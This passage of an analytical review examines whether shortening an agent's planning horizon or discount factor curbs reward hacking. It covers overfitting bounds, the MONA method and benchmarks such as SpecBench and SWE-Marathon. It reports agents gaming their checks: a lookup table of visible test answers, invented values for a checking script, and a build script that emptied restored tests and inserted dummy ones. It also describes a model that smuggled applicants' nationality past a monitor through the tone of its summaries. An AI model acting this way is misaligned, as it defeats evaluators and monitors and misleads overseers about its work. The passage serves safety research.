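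They explain this as overfitting. In ordinary machine learning, a very flexible model fits the accidents of a small dataset and then does badly on new data. Here, flexibility corresponds to the number of policies that the agent might end up choosing. For fixed states, actions and rewards, these are the policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, transitions don't matter, so there is only one such policy (if no two actions tie). As γ rises, the set can gain policies but never loses any. Close to γ = 1, it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states, unless the agent can get the maximum reward in every state. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies.

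The proof that the set never shrinks works by slowing the environment down. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 for some transition probabilities. If the environment is slowed so that it stays in the same state with probability 10/11 at each step, an agent with γ = 0.99 ranks policies there exactly as an agent with γ = 0.9 does in the original. The policy is therefore also optimal at γ = 0.99 for the slowed transition probabilities.

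If the agent has seen n samples of every state-action pair, then with probability at least 1−δ its loss is at most

(γ−γₚ)/((1−γ)(1−γₚ)) · Rmax + 2Rmax/(1−γₚ)² · √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

where |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γₚ. The left-hand term is the cost derived above, which shrinks as γₚ rises. The right-hand term is the cost of the inaccurate model, which grows with γₚ and shrinks with more data. Somewhere in between there is usually a best γₚ, and it moves up as data accumulate.

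The bound indicates the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size. With ten states, two actions, 20 samples of each state-action pair, 95% confidence, |Π| = 1,024 and Rmax = 1, the right-hand term is about 117 at γₚ = 0.9 and about 11,700 at γₚ = 0.99, even though the loss cannot exceed 100.

The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs of this size with γ = 0.99 and gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten random actions each. As γₚ increased, the loss fell and then rose. The best γₚ rose with the amount of data but on average stayed below about 0.65. Choosing γₚ by cross-validation, where the agent tests each candidate on data held back from planning, came close to the best fixed value at every sample size.

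The same thing happened in a task where the agent had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times before each move. An intermediate planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

The trade-off persists in recent systems that plan with a neural network's predictions. *HaM-World* (2026) tested one such system on four control tasks, varying only the number of steps it planned ahead. The best number was between 6 and 14 on every task. At 20 steps, returns on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual setting of 6, because prediction errors had built up.

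An agent can also learn values directly, without a model of its environment. In temporal-difference learning, it moves its estimate V(s) of a state's value towards the reward it receives plus the discounted estimate for the next state, s′. Lowering the discount factor changes this target in a simple way:

r + γₚV(s′) = [r + γV(s′)] − (γ−γₚ)V(s′)

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves that, for several reinforcement learning methods, lowering the discount factor is exactly equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term. This term pulls large value estimates towards zero so that the model doesn't fit noise. In the paper's experiments, how well this regularisation worked depended strongly on the amount of data, which states the data covered and how quickly the starting state stopped affecting later states.

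### Does this help with a wrong reward?

Most of this argument doesn't apply to reward hacking. Overfitting goes away with enough data, but the warehouse counter gives the same misleading reading however often the agent samples it. An agent with unlimited data can learn exactly how to rig the counter, yet the best choice in that case under Jiang and colleagues' theory is γₚ = γ.

Their counting argument also assumes a fixed, known reward. They point out themselves that if the reward could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every discount factor. At γ = 0 a single policy remains, and it is the one that collects the most immediate proxy reward, whether or not that reward is right. Another of their theorems does cover estimated rewards, but only where the estimates are averages of noisy samples of the true reward. (It also replaces the count of policies with a measure of how well value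 functions can fit random noise, whose growth with γ they observed but didn't prove.)

A short calculation shows where the analogy breaks. Suppose the transitions are known but the proxy is wrong by up to ε everywhere. Write H and Hₚ for the effective horizons at γ and γₚ. Adding the earlier bound for uniform reward errors to the cost of the shorter horizon gives

regret ≤ (H − Hₚ) · Rmax + 2ε · Hₚ

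This bound is linear in Hₚ, so it is lowest at either the shortest or the longest horizon. If 2ε is less than Rmax, the longest horizon gives the lowest bound. If 2ε is more than Rmax, the bound exceeds any possible loss and is useless. By contrast, the errors of an inaccurate model compound, so the bound of Jiang and colleagues includes the square of Hₚ, which makes a shorter horizon worthwhile.

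The size of the errors in a flawed reward isn't enough to justify shortening the horizon. The designers also need to assume that the errors worth exploiting take many steps to reach, while most of what the designers want can be achieved sooner. Otherwise, they need another way to supply the foresight that a shorter horizon removes.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the second route. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent, trained at Google DeepMind in these experiments, optimises one step at a time, and an overseer scores each action for how useful it seems for the future. In state s, the agent should pick the action a that maximises

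rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. No later reward enters the objective, so γ is effectively 0. The approval must reflect what the overseer expects to happen, and never what actually happened after the action.

This amounts to deliberately using the mismatch that makes potential-based shaping fail. At γ = 0 the shaping terms no longer cancel, so the agent goes to states where the potential φ is high. If φ is the overseer's opinion of each state, the agent relies on the overseer's foresight instead of its own.

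In the warehouse example, approval can distinguish the two plans that discounting could not. Suppose the overseer estimates future return at γ = 0.99 and understands the packing line, but sees no point in the first rigging step and expects the agent to go back to packing afterwards.

| First action | Immediate rise in the counter | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack a parcel | 1 | 99 | 100 |
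| Start installing the packing line | 0 | 180.9 | 180.9 |
| Start rigging the counter | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Jam the scanner, if the overseer knows what it does | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Jam the scanner, if the overseer doesn't | 2 | 99 | 101 |

The agent installs the packing line, or packs parcels if there isn't one. It doesn't start rigging, because the overseer saw no benefit in it, even though the overseer never noticed that it was harmful. This is the method's main attraction, since overseers may not be able to recognise every bad plan of a very capable agent.

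The last row shows a risk of using MONA. An ordinary agent with γ = 0.99 would leave the scanner alone because it counts the parcels it would miss. But if there is no packing line to install, the MONA agent jams the scanner unless the overseer knows that jamming it is a mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues formalize the benefit with causal influence diagrams, which show what each decision can affect and what the agent gains from it. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the resulting state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing later. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer, for example by making an action look more useful than it is.

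MONA provably loses no performance if the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy. If the approval equals that state's value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both theorems measure performance by the reward in the environment. If that reward is the warehouse counter, approval based on the optimal policy would reward rigging the counter.

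### Three tests

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two-step tasks. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards at each step and differed only in that ordinary training passed the second step's reward back to the first.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten test cases and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, many with the same expected answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. It got a higher training reward than the MONA model but scored lower on good-quality held-out tests. This pattern held on average over ten training runs per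 method. The starting point was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

The loan task tested whether a model would smuggle information past a monitor. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model scored +1 for matching the rewarded decision and −1 for not matching it, so a model that ignored nationality could score at most 0.4 on average.

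The MONA model scored about that, and the ordinary model scored more, though the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while its summary for an otherwise identical English applicant included a warning about an "extremely low margin". When the researchers switched the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not.

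Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, made it possible to test longer horizons. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, after which a camera detects the box and ends the episode. The flawed reward gives 1 for every box pushed in, so the agent can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both in. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended, sometimes with random noise added.

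With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time did the task properly, and agents blocked the camera more often as their horizons grew longer. When approval was noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon length that gave good performance without hacking. Without any approval, agents with short horizons often failed at the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

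This is the paper's most direct evidence that the horizon itself matters, because the researchers varied only the horizon. But the approval came from a policy that already knew the right answer. The grid world therefore shows that a myopic agent follows good advice, but doesn't test whether a real overseer could give it.

### Hacks that remain

MONA is meant to prevent hacks that need several steps, none of which is rewarding on its own. If every step of the rigging raised the counter by 1.1, an agent that expected the usual approval would take each step for its immediate reward. In the programming task, a model could skip the trivial tests and write code that looks up the expected answers one by one, which needs no planning across steps. Telling users what they want to hear is another one-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues suggest other remedies for such hacks, such as better tools for overseers.

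Designers choose what counts as one step. If a coding agent's whole working day is a single step, MONA does not address plans carried out within that day. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can still evaluate accurately, and they expect this to become a severe constraint for highly capable agents.

Approval can also reintroduce the hack. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the outcome served as approval for the summary. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality through tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it. Prediction markets could have a similar flaw, since traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. MONA becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as approval tracks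 real outcomes more closely.

Even with good approval, it is hard to state a guarantee that a shorter horizon prevents reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues also consider a version that counts rewards in full for a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. A cut-off before the tenth step removes the incentive for a ten-step set-up, however large the final reward, whereas with a discount factor above zero a large enough reward could still make the set-up worthwhile. But an agent can still stumble into a long hack if the early steps happen to be rewarding. A longer horizon also doesn't always help, even when the reward is correct. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The theory also covers only what training rewards, and a model trained at γ = 0 can still behave in ways that span many steps.

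### What MONA gives up

MONA gives up plans whose value the overseer can't see, but it doesn't have to give up plans just because they are long. If the warehouse overseer didn't understand the packing line, the agent would keep packing by hand and the designers would lose 80.9, the same amount they lose when the agent plans at γ = 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that needed those experts' approval would probably never have learned it. Because Go has a perfectly specified reward, requiring their approval would not have prevented any reward hacking. In a task with a flawed reward, a surprising move might be either a discovery or a hack, and MONA keeps the agent from learning it in both cases.

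Because of this drawback, they advised against using MONA for 2025 systems and recommended closer monitoring instead. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor, since ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach a model to evade it.

### Learned approval

A practical version of MONA would need approval from people or trained models, not from a policy that already encodes the solution. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test this. He first checked the original result for a neural-network agent in the grid world. After ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% with MONA. These figures come from the original team's released data, so they confirm its analysis but are not an independent replication.

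Heath then replaced the perfect approval with the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had a single run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

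Another weakness of the design as a test of MONA is that someone must label examples of hacks before a classifier can be trained to recognise them. Labelling them is easy in a grid world with a known exploit, but MONA was meant to work when the overseer can't recognise the hack.

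## What do trained agents show about horizon and reward hacking?

The theorems assume that an agent's behaviour follows from the horizon of its objective. A trained agent may plan over a longer or shorter horizon than that. In 2026, several groups measured reward hacking on long tasks, but they varied task length, not the discount factor.

### What γ does during training

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which estimates the return from each state. When an action turns out better than the critic expected, the algorithm makes that action more likely. To raise the discounted return from the start of a run, it should change the policy's parameters in the direction

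Σₜ γᵗ · Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The advantage, Aₜ, is the discounted return that followed the action minus the critic's estimate.

The discount factor appears twice in this formula. Inside Aₜ, it sets how much credit an action gets for later rewards. In front of Aₜ, the factor γᵗ reduces the weight of updates from later steps in a run. At γ = 0.9, an update from step 50 has about 0.5% of the weight of one from step 0.

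Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) report in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that practitioners usually keep the discount in the critic but drop the factor γᵗ from the actor's updates. This doesn't change the final result if the policy has separate parameters for every state, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on when the agent reaches it. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the altered updates still reach the optimal return in such cases. The warehouse agent would therefore still start rigging the counter at γ = 0.933.

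A neural network shares parameters between states, so it may have to trade off performance in one state against performance in another. Suppose it can't distinguish a situation at step 0 from one at step 20, and some action gains 1 in the first but loses 2 in the second. At γ = 0.9, the full formula weights the later loss by γ²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so the action has a net gain of 0.76. Without γᵗ, it has a net loss of 1. The 2025 analysis also covers shared parameters, and its error bound shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

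Designers may also discount just to reduce noise. If every reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the return has a standard deviation of 2.3 at γ = 0.9, 7.1 at γ = 0.99 and 31.6 over 1,000 undiscounted steps. Zhang and colleagues consider designers who care about undiscounted reward but train with a discounted critic, and interpret that choice as a trade-off between bias, variance and how well the network can represent the values.

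For language models, the effect of γ also depends on what counts as a step. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step and the reward comes after 10,000 tokens, γ = 0.99 reduces the reward's value at the first token to about 10⁻⁴⁴ of its full size. Even γ = 0.9999 leaves only 37% of it. Designers who discount per token therefore need γ to be 1 or extremely close to it. If the whole response is one action, there is no discounting within it.

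### Learners with γ = 0 that don't act myopically

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether setting γ to 0 is enough to produce myopic behaviour. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs 0.5 immediately and adds 1 to the reward at the next step:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
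|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5, so cooperation is optimal when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0, the agent should always defect.

When trained with a basic policy-gradient method and γ = 0, the agent almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards and each agent's γ stayed the same.

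One reason cooperation can emerge is that selection can reward results over a longer period than an agent's own updates do. But cooperation also emerged when selection took place after every move. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on its previous move too, so its current reward tends to be high. Selection then favours it even though no part of the system took future rewards into account.

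This correlation can also mislead a single agent. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with γ = 0 and a random move 10% of the time. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. It couldn't see its previous move, so it kept only one estimate per action. When it mostly defected, it kept receiving −0.5, and its estimate for defecting soon fell. That estimate then recovered slowly because the agent rarely tried defecting while it mostly cooperated.

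These agents were tiny, and in the policy-gradient version a single number controlled the policy. Still, the experiment shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, and that behaviour that is rewarded later can arise without planning. Similarly, if designers trained many warehouse agents at γ = 0.9 and kept the one with the highest counter reading after 1,000 steps, they might select one that had accidentally rigged the counter.

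Krueger and colleagues proposed moving agents between copies of the environment, so that an agent that cooperates doesn't collect the later benefit itself. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and selection after every move. The method failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so a test on weaker recommenders could have missed it.

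### Does the reward become the agent's goal?

Turner's argument that reward need not become a trained agent's goal also applies to the discount factor. During training, γ scales how much later rewards contribute to the updates. The trained network need not represent γ, and its learned habits or goals may concern a different time horizon from the one γ implies.

One reply is that training still favours policies with a high discounted return, whatever their internal goals. In the population experiment, for example, selection increased cooperation among agents with no representation of the future. But this holds only in situations like those in training, so an agent that learned not to start a ten-step exploit might still finish one that it found nearly complete.

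Some models reason about how others will score their work. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested language-model agents on multi-step tasks. Among models that expose their reasoning, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. One model noted which fields a checking script required, then invented plausible values for them. This shows that a model can take the scoring into account, but not that it values a high score for its own sake or that its training discount limits how far ahead it plans.

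Language models also learn about the future before any reinforcement learning. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a model that predicts the next move in a strong player's chess game, which does better if it works out how the opponent will respond several moves later. The model may therefore learn to look ahead even if its only objective is to predict the next token. The essay distinguishes this ability from valuing future outcomes, since a model could look far ahead and still not give up accuracy now for a benefit later.

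The prisoner's dilemma test is hard to use on a finished language model. In *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, one of the test's creators explains that it was made to evaluate learning algorithms, and that there is no obvious way to tell a language model its goal. If the model cooperates, it may only be imitating far-sighted people in its training text. One suggestion in the discussion is to run the test in an invented language, far enough from the training data to make simple imitation unlikely.

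### Larger programs and hidden tests

*SpecBench* measures reward hacking on 30 programming tasks, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents can see tests that check each required feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, without adding any requirements. The score is the share of visible tests an agent passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes.

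The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution has under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those with over 25,000 lines. Program size explained only about 21% of the variation in the benchmark's fit of the largest gaps, so some small programs also had gaps.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex took the most extreme approach when it had to write a compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. As in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, selection favoured the exploit regardless of why the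 agent had produced it.

Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A gap between visible and hidden test results may reflect weak programming more than an attempt to exploit the tests. When researchers made tests of combined features visible, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it rose by 25 points.

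More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an earlier paper by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, found the opposite pattern in four environments with flawed rewards. More capable agents typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and sometimes the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold.

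The two results are compatible. Pan and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on a flawed reward, where greater capability helps an agent exploit the flaw. *SpecBench* tested models that had finished training, and models that are better at programming are more likely to make all the features work together. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that more capable models would hack less if developers trained them on the visible tests.

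### A jump at the fifth step

Thaman's benchmark counts specific actions as exploits, such as reading the grader's files, changing a test or inventing a result to skip a step. Its tasks include data processing, log analysis, code optimisation and recovering missing records. In the longer task chains, each step needs the output of the previous ones.

Thaman tested 13 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on chains of one to seven steps. The exploit rate was low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four steps, and jumped to an average of 8.1% at five. It then levelled off or fell slightly. Each model was tested on only five chains of each length, so the 8.1% average corresponds to about five of 65 chains.

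Thaman attributes the jump to verifiability. In the first four steps, agents can check their own work, for example by counting records. The fifth step is the first whose grading depends on something they can't see, such as hidden data or a memory limit that only the grader measures. This explanation fits all four kinds of task. However, Thaman didn't move the uncheckable step to another position, which would have separated the effect of verifiability from that of length.

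Length alone can also raise the rate of cheating, because a longer chain offers more opportunities. An agent with an independent 1% chance of cheating at each step would cheat in 1% of one-step chains and 6.8% of seven-step chains, even without planning ahead.

In another comparison, Thaman made the tasks harder to complete honestly but left the available exploits unchanged. Successful honest runs then took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for every model, from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

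The warehouse example shows why this can happen without a change in the horizon. If honest work yields only half a parcel per step, the ten-step exploit becomes optimal above γ = 0.871 instead of 0.933. An agent with γ = 0.9 would then switch from packing to rigging because honest work had become less valuable.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, exploited the tasks at a rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share a base architecture and pretraining, but their later training differs in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone that of its discount factor. Simple protections, such as hiding the grader's files and checking each step, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no effect on task success.

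### Exploits as shortcuts

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used still longer tasks. They gave agents 20 software projects that they estimated would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and limited the agents to between two and ten hours, depending on the project. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each project, for 1,300 runs. A language model helped review the runs for signs of cheating.

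Agents attempted an exploit in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%. None of the 132 submitted exploits earned any reward. The submission rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates are lower bounds because the review could find only exploits that left traces.

Several attempts took more than 30 steps. In one, an agent had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing software across many computers. After about 25 steps, it concluded that the task wasn't feasible. The grader would restore the original tests before running them, so the agent wrote a build script to empty the tests after the restore and insert 3,005 dummy ones. The grader's integrity checks caught the tampering.

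The exploits in *SWE-Marathon* used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, so they differ from the warehouse exploit, which has a long set-up. A 30-step exploit is a shortcut if the honest solution takes hundreds of steps, and discounting makes shortcuts more attractive.

Suppose honest work takes 1,000 steps and has a 90% chance of earning a reward of 1 at the end, while an exploit takes 200 steps and has a 45% chance of the same reward. Without discounting, honest work is better. The exploit becomes better when γ falls below about 0.9991, an effective horizon of about 1,155 steps. Shortening the horizon would therefore encourage this exploit, much as a low γ makes the warehouse agent jam the scanner.

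The failed exploits also weren't necessarily optimal, so the results show what current agents tend to do when work becomes difficult rather than which policy maximises their reward. An exploit that the grader catches scores 0, the same as an honest failure, so an agent that can't complete the task loses nothing by trying one. But no configuration solved more than 30% of the tasks, and an agent that gives up too early on a feasible task loses a chance of reward.

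Cheating can also distort measurements of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A graph of cheating against time horizon would be hard to interpret, because the scoring method could change a model's measured time horizon.

### Why task length can't stand in for γ

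These benchmarks compare finished models, and the researchers neither varied nor reported the discount factor γ used in training, so none of the benchmarks tests the theorems about horizons. Measuring the effect of γ would require training models that differ only in γ.

If developers lengthen a task without changing γ, the final reward has less influence on a discounting agent's early actions, and the agent doesn't become more far-sighted. At γ = 0.999, a reward after 100 steps has 90% of its full weight, and a reward after 5,000 steps has less than 1%.

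Longer tasks also differ from short ones in other ways. In *SpecBench*, tasks with under 10,000 lines had an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or about ten tests per thousand lines. Tasks with over 25,000 lines had 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. The larger programs were harder to write, and the visible tests checked much less of each one. In Thaman's chains, the first step that can't be checked appears at the same length at which exploits jump.

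The shape of the results can't identify the cause, because the warehouse model and Thaman's verifiability explanation both predict a jump followed by a plateau. In the warehouse model, the jump occurs when the horizon becomes long enough for an exploit to be worthwhile. The experiments that varied the horizon directly, in Karwowski and colleagues' random MDPs and the MONA grid world, used much simpler agents than the ones that produced these results.

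### Does hacking grow with the number of tools?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a theoretical reason to expect more reward hacking from agents with more tools. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort between many dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If designers give a dimension the weight w, the agent gives it the weight

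(1−λ)w + λr

where r is the evaluation's weight on that dimension, or zero if the evaluation doesn't cover it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation influences the agent. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designers would want, and usually puts in less.

They then assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality and that a fixed share of tool pairs each add another. With T tools, there are T(T−1)/2 pairs, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of T. If evaluation spending grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions evaluated falls towards zero.

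This result about coverage follows from the assumptions. Wang and Huang also claim that hacking becomes ever more severe, but that requires the distortion to increase as coverage falls, which they don't prove. A counterexample fits their own model. Suppose that all dimensions matter equally, every pair of tools adds one, and the evaluation covers five dimensions per tool and weights them correctly. Let λ be 0.5 and let quality be the square root of effort. The designers then lose the following share of the best achievable quality:

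| Tools | Share of dimensions covered | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 32% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

The loss shrinks again when the evaluation covers almost nothing, because it then diverts little of the agent's effort from everything else. If the evaluation covered nothing, the agent would divide its effort exactly as the designers want.

The result is very different if the evaluation puts great weight on the few dimensions it covers. If there are 100 equally important dimensions and the evaluation gives one of them 100 times its proper weight, the designers lose about 80% of the achievable quality. So we can't tell how severe the hacking is from the number of tools alone. We also need to know how the evaluation's weights change as developers add tools.

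Wang and Huang's model covers a single period and has no discount factor, and they report no experiments. They suggest giving the same AI model more tools and measuring the quality of its work on dimensions that the evaluation doesn't cover. This experiment would test how tools affect quality, but not whether a longer horizon causes hacking, because an agent with 100 tools may still finish a task in two steps.

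### An experiment that would isolate γ

A direct test would train copies of one model with the same environment, proxy reward, tools and episode length, and change only γ. A software version of the warehouse would work well because the theory gives exact predictions for it. Each tool call would count as one step, and episodes would last 1,000 steps, long enough that the end of the episode would barely affect early choices at the discount factors below.

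The researchers should start different episodes with different amounts of the rigging already complete. Otherwise, an agent might avoid a long exploit simply because it never discovered the payoff. If the rigged counter rises by 2 per step and honest work raises it by 1, the optimal choices at the start of an episode are:

| Rigging steps remaining | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
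| 1 | rig | rig | rig | rig |
| 5 | work | rig | rig | rig |
| 10 | work | work | rig | rig |
| 30 | work | work | work | rig |
| 100 | work | work | work | work |

If trained agents followed this pattern, including at set-up lengths absent from training, that would be good evidence that the training discount controls how far ahead they look. If agents trained at γ = 0.8 began ten-step exploits, they might be using foresight from earlier training, or some form of selection might be favoring longer-term results. To rule out selection, the researchers would have to choose in advance which checkpoint to evaluate, instead of keeping the one with the highest long-run reward. They would also need to report whether they dropped γᵗ from the policy update.

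If agents trained at γ = 0.99 kept packing with ten steps left, they might not have learned the exploit, or they might recognise it as cheating and avoid it. Giving them a legitimate investment with the same losses and gains in reward, such as the second packing line, would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that builds the line but doesn't rig the counter can plan far enough ahead, so something other than its horizon must be stopping it. The experiment would also be a small test of retargetability, with γ as the adjustable input instead of the reward.

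The experiment should also include a shortcut, such as jamming the scanner for an immediate gain. Agents with a low γ should take it more often. If lowering γ reduced use of both the long exploit and the shortcut, the cause would probably be something other than the shorter horizon, such as the agents having learned less overall. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with harder honest work, or with steps that the agent can't check, while keeping the set-up length fixed.
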